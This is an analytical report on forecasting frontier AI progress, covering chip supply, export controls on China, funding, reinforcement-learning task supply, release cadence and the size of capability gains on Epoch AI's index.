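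These chips also need packaging and fast memory, so the supply of both must have grown too. Of the proposed bottlenecks, this is the one suppliers came closest to removing by making more.

However, 2.5-fold growth is slower than the fourfold growth in training runs that Epoch AI started from. A developer whose computing power grew 2.5-fold each year would need another factor of 1.6 every year to keep its largest run growing fourfold. It could train for longer or take chips away from experiments and customers, but after four years the missing factor would be about 6.6, which would be hard to make up either way. Chip supply can therefore slow the growth of training runs even while chip production is at record levels.

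### The chip shortage in China

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so Chinese developers get much less of the worldwide supply. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

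Chinese developers have responded to export controls partly by concentrating on open models built with "good enough" technology, according to the German broadcaster DW. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Claude Fable 5 on important benchmarks. That result makes it hard to argue that the controls keep every Chinese developer far from the frontier.

OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions*, however, cites three people familiar with the matter who said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips, including the advanced Blackwell generation. White House official Michael Kratsios said the training took place in Thailand, where US rules might allow Chinese companies to use such chips. Moonshot was looking for more of them to develop its next generation, K4. Kimi K3 is therefore better evidence that Moonshot found a way around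 export controls than that it could match American models with Chinese hardware.

The shortage also affected Moonshot after training. Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026) reports that demand for Kimi K3 strained Moonshot's computing power so badly that the company paused new subscriptions. A developer can have enough chips to train a competitive model but too few to serve its customers.

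US export policy has been inconsistent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that the decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China helps Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term and does not appear to weaken China's efforts to replace American hardware. To restrict remote access, rather than just shipments, officials have to track who uses the computing power and how much, as well as where the chips go.

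A US rule on remote access to advanced AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for these chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access to the chips entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026).

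That prediction assumes the worst case, comes from a company with an interest in the rule, and could not yet be tested as of December 2026. Moonshot might obtain some chips under licence or rely more on Chinese ones. If the prediction is right, extrapolating from Moonshot's recent release rate would predict twice as many major models as it publishes. The frontier could keep advancing at the same rate, since American developers would still have their chips.

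### Money

Epoch AI mostly left investment decisions out of its 2024 study, although it noted that continued scaling would depend on developers' willingness to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Spending cannot keep growing at its past rate for long. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues reported for hardware, hypothetical spending of $100 billion a year would reach $3.9 trillion a year after four years, more than a tenth of US annual output.

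OpenAI still spends far more than it earns. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) that third-quarter revenue had almost tripled from a year earlier, but that OpenAI made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It therefore spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue. Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

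Investors also became more worried that autumn. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy share index, fell 5.5%. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), Reuters attributed the Nasdaq's fall to doubts about financing and returns on AI spending, and to fears that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

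Falling share prices make it more expensive for a developer to raise new money, though they do not immediately reduce the money it already has. The higher cost matters most to companies that cannot pay for expansion out of profits, so OpenAI is more exposed than Google, whose other businesses are very profitable. Investors had not abandoned AI companies altogether, since Newsroom America mentions that Anthropic had a blockbuster stock market flotation around the same time.

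A shortage of money had not yet slowed frontier AI development by December 2026, but the record on funding is less reassuring than the record on most other proposed bottlenecks. Developers still need outside investment, and their revenue would have to grow a great deal for them to do without it. Keeping training runs modest limits the cost of training, but does much less to reduce the cost of experiments or of serving customers.

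### Tasks for reinforcement learning

RL needs tasks of the right difficulty with answers that a computer or another model can check. In a common form of RL, the model attempts the same task several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the task.

Suppose a model attempts a pass-or-fail task in groups of eight. If it succeeds half the time, all eight results will match in fewer than 1% of groups. Once it succeeds 99% of the time, they will match in about 92% of groups, and the task will be almost useless for further training. Developers therefore need harder tasks as their models improve.

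Evaluators have already found hard tasks difficult to produce. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, because it did not have enough hard tasks ready to use. Training tasks don't have to meet the same standards as published tests, but developers need far more of them than METR does.

Limits on compute are another reason to expect a slowdown. RL began as a small part of training, so developers could increase it quickly without greatly increasing their total spending. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL took a sizeable share of compute.

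Suppose, for example, that RL starts at 1% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while total training compute grows threefold. RL's share would reach 3% after one year, 11% after two and 37% after three. In the fourth year, RL would need more than all the available compute. From then on, it could grow no faster than total compute unless developers got more out of each operation.

The later stages of training already use about as much compute as pretraining, but the expected slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's latest update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is again tenfold growth a year. The forecast could still be right about 2027.

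*Slowdown After 2028* raises the possibility that RL mostly brings out abilities a model gained in pretraining, rather than creating new ones. If so, adding more RL training tasks would eventually stop helping. Continued fast progress on METR's tasks is evidence against reaching such a limit early, although pretraining also improved during 2026 and might account for part of the gain.

Developers appear to have worked around the shortage of RL tasks so far, but they publish little about how many tasks they have or where they get them. Outsiders can see whether models keep improving, but they have to guess how close the supply is to running out.

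### Judgement on work that is hard to check

RL is hard to apply to tasks like choosing a good research question, because people may disagree for years about whether it was a good one. If models improve only at tasks with checkable answers, they could become excellent programmers and still depend on people to decide what to work on.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added judgement tasks to METR's tests, including one in which models design evaluations. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but Newsroom America reports some improvement on the task: METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

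In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset that METR (2026) had included in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which contains 951 critiques of positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the underlying questions, so the researchers rated how good each critique was rather than whether its conclusion was true.

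One example concerns whether facts alone can tell us what somebody ought to do. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The human raters scored the strength of this objection between 0 and 0.1 out of 1, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, while Claude Opus 4 scored it 0.9. A better critique attacks the second premise, because it implies that her beliefs about what people ought to do are true.

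Cooper and colleagues score a model by comparing its ranking of critiques with a human rater's. A pair in the right order has no error. A reversed pair has an error equal to the difference between the human's ratings, so reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.2 gives an error of 0.7. They average these errors over the pairs for each position, then over all positions. More capable models generally did better, but reasoning at length before answering did not usually help, so the methods behind recent gains in mathematics may not work as well here.

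One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the test's 951 critiques, so a model may lose points for disagreeing with her on a question where reasonable people differ. Cooper and colleagues also suspect that a model could score well by recognising style, because the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong.

METR saw similar failures in research work. In June, it found that Claude Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task and prioritized the wrong information. In its November summary, METR (2026) reported that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at checkable tasks. But it still thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

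OpenAI found the same kind of gap when it tested models on tasks from its own employees. The models did worse on these than on METR's original tasks, which were easier to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap using data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google, which would make the chart-based estimates roughly nine and six hours.

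Naam compares measurements of real work with horizons estimated from the models' ECI scores, so errors in those estimates could explain part of the gap. Real tasks also differ from test tasks in ways besides the amount of judgement they require. For instance, an employee may leave out information that a test would supply. The ratios are strong evidence that METR's horizons do not transfer directly to office work, but they do not show that judgement is the cause.

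For a forecast, the rate of improvement matters more than the size of the gap. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. METR has too few judgement tasks to establish a trend, and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" its bar in a year isn't enough to predict how long the next step will take. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

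AI models lack judgement that research requires, so people still supply it, as they did when AI progress was slower. This lack is therefore more likely to limit how much AI can speed up research than to slow progress below its earlier rate. Developers have partly worked around it by giving models the parts of the work that can be checked.

### What could still slow every developer

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that existing trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can probably all continue to 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not. Automated research might also change the trend, possibly by speeding progress up.

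Chips are a particular risk because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia and Google design. A long interruption to its production would affect nearly every frontier developer, and none of them could quickly buy equivalent chips elsewhere. Existing data centres would keep working, so developers could still train new models, but only with the computing power they already had.

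A general loss of investor confidence would also affect many developers at once. Companies with large profits could keep spending for longer, but they might cut back too if they no longer expected a return. Data and latency look less likely to stop the whole field in the next few years, because training runs are far below the limits Epoch AI estimated.

*Slowdown After 2028* describes how several of these problems could combine. It forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so the next increase as large as the one in the roughly six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. If RL also failed to create general new abilities, and the models of about 2030 still could not overcome the problem, further progress might take decades. If capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, as Ho and colleagues found, progress from larger training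 runs would slow by the same factor of three to four.

The forecast gives less weight to algorithms than the evidence from 2026 supports, although better algorithms might not make up for the lost compute indefinitely.

A shortage of money or construction capacity would take time to affect releases, because developers will train their next few models mostly in data centres that already exist or are nearly finished. If a typical large site takes one to two years to build, a cut in funding for new sites in December 2026 would mostly have removed compute due in 2028.

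## How often are frontier models released?

In 2026, the major AI developers together released a new model of some kind about every day and a half, and a new main model about every eight days. Releases that set a record on Epoch AI's index came about every six weeks. A forecaster therefore has to decide which kind of release to count before predicting the next one.

Anthropic's releases show how much this choice matters. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the company released four versions of Claude Opus, then the most capable line it offered to the public. All four were main models, but none set a record when it came out. They ranked second, second, third and fourth among all scored models at release, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, *Claude Opus 4.6*, *Claude Opus 4.7* and *Claude Opus 4.8* pages.

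### Published counts

The investor Tunguz (2026) counted the major developers' models in the catalogue of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The count has been about 20 a month since November 2025, with no upward or downward trend.

Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) lists 223 public language models from ten developers. Software compiled the list from an online tracker, and Keenable warns that the list may contain errors. Segreto's *The Release Clock* (2026) counts only main models, 67 from seven developers, and treats models that one company released on the same day as a single release.

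| Average days between releases | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keenable, public language models | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Segreto, main models | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) compares five developers. In the year to June 2026, Anthropic released six major versions, OpenAI five, Google four, DeepSeek two and Meta none. Since 2023, Anthropic had roughly tripled its annual rate and OpenAI had more than doubled its rate. The other three showed no sustained acceleration.

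These counts disagree in large part because they cover different periods. In Keenable's list, annual releases quadrupled from 2023 to 2025 but grew only about 12% from 2025 to 2026. Tunguz's count starts in November 2025, so it would miss most of the speed-up.

Sources also differ on what counts as a frontier release. SwiftAlerts excludes minor updates but includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which another analyst might call minor updates. SwiftAlerts and Segreto report that Meta released no frontier model after Llama 4 in April 2025. But Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and scores it higher than any model DeepSeek had released by then.

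### Recounting from dated releases

Epoch AI gives a release date for every model it scores, so releases can be counted the same way for every developer. The table below shows the number of days on which each developer released at least one scored model, including small models and minor updates.

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 13 August | 2026 pace, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
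| Anthropic | 4 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Google | 6 | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Meta | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| xAI | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Moonshot | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Anthropic released models almost three times as often in 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI also released its main models more often, but its total releases rose only from eight a year to about ten.

Part of the explanation is how OpenAI names its models. In August and November 2024 it released new versions of GPT-4o under the same name, so a count of main models would probably leave them out. In 2026 it gave its updates new numbers, such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the same count would include them. The new numbers also reflected larger gains in capability than the 2024 updates had brought.

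Epoch AI needs at least four benchmark results to score a model, so its data leave out some releases. These omissions may partly explain the low 2024 figures for xAI and Moonshot.

### The pooling effect

The gap between releases in the whole field can shrink even if no company speeds up. If five developers each release a model every 100 days, the field produces one every 20 days on average. With ten such developers, it produces one every 10 days. In general, if developers' average gaps are g₁, g₂ and so on, the average gap G for all of them together is given by

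1/G = 1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + …

Segreto says the fall in the industry-wide gap is largely due to this effect. But in Segreto's own data, individual companies also appear to have sped up a great deal. Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 35. In annual terms, the two companies together went from about 7 main releases to 23, while all seven developers went from about 13 to 46. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore account for about half the increase.

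In Epoch AI's data, the total for the seven developers rose from 26 release days in 2024 to a pace of about 54 a year in 2026. xAI and Moonshot went from one release day between them in 2024 to a combined pace of 13 a year in 2026, which accounts for more than two fifths of the increase.

The pooled rate is of little use to a business that uses only one developer's models. A forecast of when that developer will release its next model should start from the gaps between its past releases.

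### Smaller steps, shorter gaps

A developer can also release models more often without making faster progress, by putting less improvement into each one. If its best internal model improves by 12 points a year, it could release a model every six months, each 6 points better than the last, or every month, each 1 point better.

The switch to monthly releases does bring a one-time gain. With six-monthly releases, users wait an average of three months for each improvement, so the public model is on average 3 points behind the internal one. With monthly releases, the average gap is only half a point. The public therefore gains an extra 2.5 points during the switch, which a forecaster could mistake for faster research.

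Segreto also argues that in recent years developers stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship and began to release intermediate versions, a change they can make only once. Halving the gap between releases again would need another cause, such as faster training or automated research.

It is risky to extend the trend in gaps between releases. Segreto calculates that if gaps kept halving, the industry would release a new frontier model every day by about 2029, but expects individual developers to take longer. At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, each daily release would improve on the last by an average of 0.04 points. Epoch AI's margin of error for a single model is several points, so nobody could tell from the index whether a new model was better than the previous one.

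### Record-setting releases

Counting only record-setting releases reduces these problems, because a weaker model is excluded however often its developer updates it. The table combines Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 with two later records from Epoch AI's *Models*.

| Release date | Model | Developer | Days since last record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | – |
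| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 96 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 104 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 16 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 55 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 58 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 61 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 42 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 23 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 56 |
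| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 28 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 49 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 47 |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 84 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 2 |

The 12 gaps between releases up to June 2026 averaged 53 days. The first six averaged 65 days and the last six 41. This suggests a substantial speed-up, but the 24-day difference has a standard error of about 14 days, and most of it comes from the two long gaps at the start. From March to October 2025, the average was already down to 48 days.

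Of the two gaps since June, one is the longest since early 2025 and the other is the shortest in the series. They average 43 days, so the recent average barely changes. By late November, the highest score on Epoch AI's index was 173, compared with 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September. Epoch AI had raised some older models' scores by a point or two in the meantime, too little to explain the difference, so developers almost certainly set at least one more record. That would make at least 15 new records in the 814 days from o1-mini's release to 5 December 2026, or one every 54 days or less on average.

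The list can change when Epoch AI recalculates its scores. In a summer 2026 analysis, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 161.0, so Fable 5 had not set a record. By September the scores were 161.7 and 162.5, which made Fable 5 a record-setter. SentiSense's *GPT-6 Astra is cheaper than Anthropic's best, not smarter* reports that Epoch AI first gave Astra a score of 169, against a previous best of 163. Fable 5.1's score of 164 seems to have been added later, giving it a two-day lead that was not visible at the time.

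Using another index can also change the list. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which combines a different set of tests, Fable 5.1 remained first after Astra's release.

Forecasters also have some choice about which dates to use. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025, so using announcement dates would place o3 almost four months earlier.

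### How long a model stays in the lead

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days. Epoch AI found that none of the 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, stayed ahead for a third as long, and their median lead was about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a new record, and some leads would last longer if it required a statistically significant difference.

GPT-4's lead ended when four models from four developers reached or passed roughly its level within four weeks (Willison, 2024, *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*).

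The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* attributes the shorter leads since then to fiercer competition. That is only part of the explanation, because in seven of the 12 record changes between September 2024 and June 2026, one OpenAI model replaced another. A company can therefore hold the record for much longer than any one of its models. OpenAI held it for 216 days, from 16 April to 18 November 2025, with four successive models.

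Leads are also short on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers users prefer. AIgazine reports that top models there stay in first place for about 35 days on average.

### Two models of release timing

The likelihood of a release next month depends on both the average gap of 53 days and whether the chance of a release changes as time passes.

In the simplest model, the chance of a release is the same every day. If the average gap is g days, the probability of waiting more than t days is

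P(T > t) = e^(−t/g)

Under this model, a long wait doesn't make a release any more likely tomorrow. Another model assumes that the daily chance starts at zero after each release and rises in proportion to the time since then. With the same average gap,

P(T > t) = e^(−(π/4)(t/g)²)

The two give very different forecasts for the next 30 days if the average gap is 53 days:

| Days since the last release | Constant chance | Rising chance |
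|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 22% |
| 30 | 43% | 53% |
| 60 | 43% | 72% |

The constant-chance model predicts many very short gaps and a few very long ones, while the rising-chance model predicts more even gaps. One way to compare them with the data is to divide the standard deviation of the gaps by their average. This ratio should be about 1 if the chance is constant and about 0.52 if it rises in the way described above. The dates in Epoch AI's data give these results:

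| Releases | Number of gaps | Average gap, in days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5 | 6 | 71 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, numbered versions | 7 | 56 | 0.45 |
| Records to June 2026 | 12 | 53 | 0.50 |
| Seven developers pooled, January to August 2026 | 32 | 6 | 0.83 |

A chance of release that rises with time since the last release fits a single developer. After a release, the developer needs time to improve the model and test the next version, so another main model the following week is unlikely. The shortest gap between Opus versions was 42 days. The ratios are rough because there are only six or seven gaps for each company, but both are well below 1.

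A constant chance of release is a better approximation for the whole field. One developer may have just released a model while another is almost ready, and when many schedules overlap, the time since anyone's last release is little help in predicting the next one. Probability theory predicts this result when there are many independent developers and none accounts for most of the releases. Seven developers are enough to bring the ratio fairly close to 1.

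Any developer can set a record, but OpenAI set ten of the 13 up to June 2026, so the gaps between records largely follow its release schedule. If the chance of a new record had been constant, gaps this even would have occurred less than one time in twenty. The rising-chance model is therefore better for predicting records while one company sets most of them. If records become more evenly split among several companies, short gaps like the two days between Fable 5.1 and Astra should become more common.

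Neither model accounts for developers timing their releases to answer a rival, but same-day releases are weak evidence that they do. Among the seven developers' 33 releases from January to August, four pairs from different developers fell on the same day, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases on 5 February 2026. Chance alone would produce two or three such pairs.

For a forecast made on 13 August 2026, 65 days after Claude Fable 5 set its record, the constant-chance model gave a 43% probability of a new record within 30 days, and the rising-chance model gave 74%. Fable 5.1 came 19 days after the forecast, a month later than a simple 53-day rule had predicted.

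The choice between the two models matters less for forecasts of a whole year. At one record every 53 days, both predict about seven records a year, which is how many developers set in 2025. The standard deviation is about 2.6 records if the chance of a record is constant and 1.4 if it rises, so five or nine records in a year would not be surprising under either model.

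## How much does capability rise from one release to the next?

Between September 2024 and June 2026, each new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index beat the previous one by 2.2 points on average, but individual steps ranged from 0.3 to 6.0 points. The table shows Epoch AI's scores for the record-setting reasoning models. The last column shows how much capability would have risen since the previous record at a steady 14 points a year.

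| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Step | Step expected from the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | – | – |
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| o3-pro | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | fixed | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
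| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The steps come from unrounded scores. GPT-5 has no interval because its score helps define the scale.

### Unequal steps on a nearly straight line

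Longer gaps between releases did not bring larger gains. Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived after the longest gap, 104 days, and added 2.0 points. o3 arrived 16 days later and added 2.4. A forecaster who knew every release date in advance and predicted each gain by multiplying the wait by the annual rate would have been off by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.0 for a forecaster who guessed 2.2 points every time. These results fit poorly with the idea that each release is a sample of steadily rising capability.

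Even so, a straight line accounts for 98% of the variation in the 13 scores. GPT-5 Pro's score is furthest from the line, at 2.2 points below it. When small increases have left the record below the line, later ones have made up the difference. For example, the two records after GPT-5 Pro's added 4.8 points in 65 days, nearly twice the usual rate.

For this reason the line is much better at predicting a year of progress than the next model. Four pairs of records are roughly a year apart:

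| From | To | Days | Gain | Gain expected at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 359 | 12.4 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | 339 | 13.9 | 13.0 |
| o3 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 372 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| o3-pro | Claude Fable 5 | 364 | 15.0 | 14.0 |

Over a year, the forecast is off by 0.9 points on average, about the same as for a single step. But an error of one point is nearly half of a typical step and only a fourteenth of a year's progress. A real forecast would do somewhat worse, because the one-year periods overlap and the rate of 14 points a year was estimated from the same models used to test it.

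### Why records only go up

Every step in the first table is positive because the table lists only record scores, but a developer's new release sometimes scores lower than one of its earlier releases. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.7 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.6 below the March version, and xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta scored 2.9 below Grok 4.20.

Measurement error can also produce record scores even when there has been no progress. Suppose developers release 20 equally capable models, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, about the uncertainty in GPT-5.5 Pro's score. On average, chance alone would produce two or three new records after the first model, and the highest score would be 3.4 points above the models' true level. The actual rise from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 was 26 points, far too much for chance to explain,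 but chance could explain a single step of one or two points.

The size of a step also depends on which versions of a model count. OpenAI sells Pro versions of its models, which use more computation per answer. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points above GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.0 above GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5 beat the best earlier Pro model by 0.8 points and the best earlier standard model by 3.8. Its gain is therefore one of the smallest on the list of records, which includes Pro versions, but would be large if only standard versions counted.

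### Errors larger than the steps

The 90% intervals in the table are 4.7 points wide on average, more than twice the average step. The intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost entirely, so the scores don't establish which model is better. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the probability that Fable 5 is better would be about 60%.

Only one of the 12 steps, from o1-mini to o1, is large enough that the two models' intervals don't overlap. Comparisons over several releases are much more reliable, because every record's interval lies entirely above that of the record four places earlier.

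The errors may account for the uneven steps. A 90% interval 4.7 points wide corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, slightly more than the records' scatter of about 1.2 points around the trend line. True capability could have risen more smoothly than the scores did, or in jumps that the errors partly hide.

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed its statistical method so that it could directly state the probability that one model is better than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A forecaster who counted a model as a new record only if it had, for example, at least a 90% probability of being better than the previous record holder would find fewer records, with larger steps between them.

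Recalculating scores can also change the gaps between older models. In an earlier set of Epoch AI's scores, o3-pro was 2.0 points above o3, and GPT-5 was 1.3 points above o3-pro. By September 2026, those gaps were 0.5 and 2.5 points. The total rise from o3 to GPT-5 had hardly changed, but o3-pro's share of it had fallen from about three fifths to about a sixth.

### Does a new version number mean a larger step?

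Developers choose their own version numbers, and a new whole number doesn't have to reflect any particular gain in capability. The table lists OpenAI's standard models. The last column compares each one with the best model that any company had released before it.

| Model | ECI | Change from the row above | Difference from the best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | – | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | +11.4 | −5.0 |
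| GPT-5 | 150.0 | +12.4 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | +3.7 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | +2.9 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | +2.4 | −1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | +4 | +2 |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Lee uses slightly later scores, which put GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164.

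GPT-5 scored 12 points above GPT-4.5, but o1, o3 and o3-pro had already achieved most of that gain. GPT-5 improved on the best model available the day before by an ordinary amount. OpenAI numbered GPT-4.5 half a version above GPT-4, but it scored 5 points below o1, released ten weeks earlier.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced the model as "a new generation of intelligence." Astra scored 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, about twice the average change between numbered versions since GPT-5. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found a clear gain over Sol, 6 points on its own index, but scored Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 was therefore a larger step than usual for OpenAI, but not for the frontier.

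At Anthropic, whole version numbers have been less informative about the size of the gain. Claude Opus 5 scored 3.9 points above Opus 4.8, a smaller improvement than Opus 4.5 made on Opus 4.1 (5.5 points) or Opus 4.6 made on Opus 4.5 (5.0 points). Google's Gemini 4 Argon also had a new whole number, but it set no record. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it level with Claude Fable 5.1 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

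Among the record-setting releases up to June 2026, the three with new whole version numbers (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Fable 5) beat the previous record by an average of 2.0 points, and the five with a decimal in their version number beat it by an average of 2.1. The two averages are nearly the same, but eight releases are too few to rule out a modest difference.

The largest step since o1 then came from a minor version. Bogaart and colleagues report in the same issue that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release in November 2026, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster who expected a larger gain from GPT-6 than from Fable 5.2 would have been wrong.

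### Are equal steps equal gains?

Ho and colleagues suggest making capability scores easier to interpret by comparing them with the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, since many people have used both. That jump is 24 points on the current index and took 29 months. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 24 points above GPT-5 after another 15 months. But calling the two jumps equal assumes that a point means the same improvement at 130 as at 170.

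Benchmark results alone cannot establish how much capability rises between releases, because the answer depends on the scale used. Suppose four successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a test. On the logistic curve in the ECI equation, the three steps between them are nearly equal. In percentage points, the steps shrink from 23 to 15 to 7. Measured by the factor by which mistakes fall, they grow from 1.9 to 2.3 to 2.4. The same results could therefore illustrate steady, slowing or accelerating progress, although every scale puts the models in the same order.

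Combining many benchmarks doesn't solve this problem. If we doubled every gap in the upper half of a capability scale, and stretched the curves linking capability to benchmark scores to match, the new scale would predict exactly the same results as the old one. Epoch AI avoids this ambiguity by assuming a logistic curve for every benchmark. That convention is reasonable, but it determines how large the steps between releases are.

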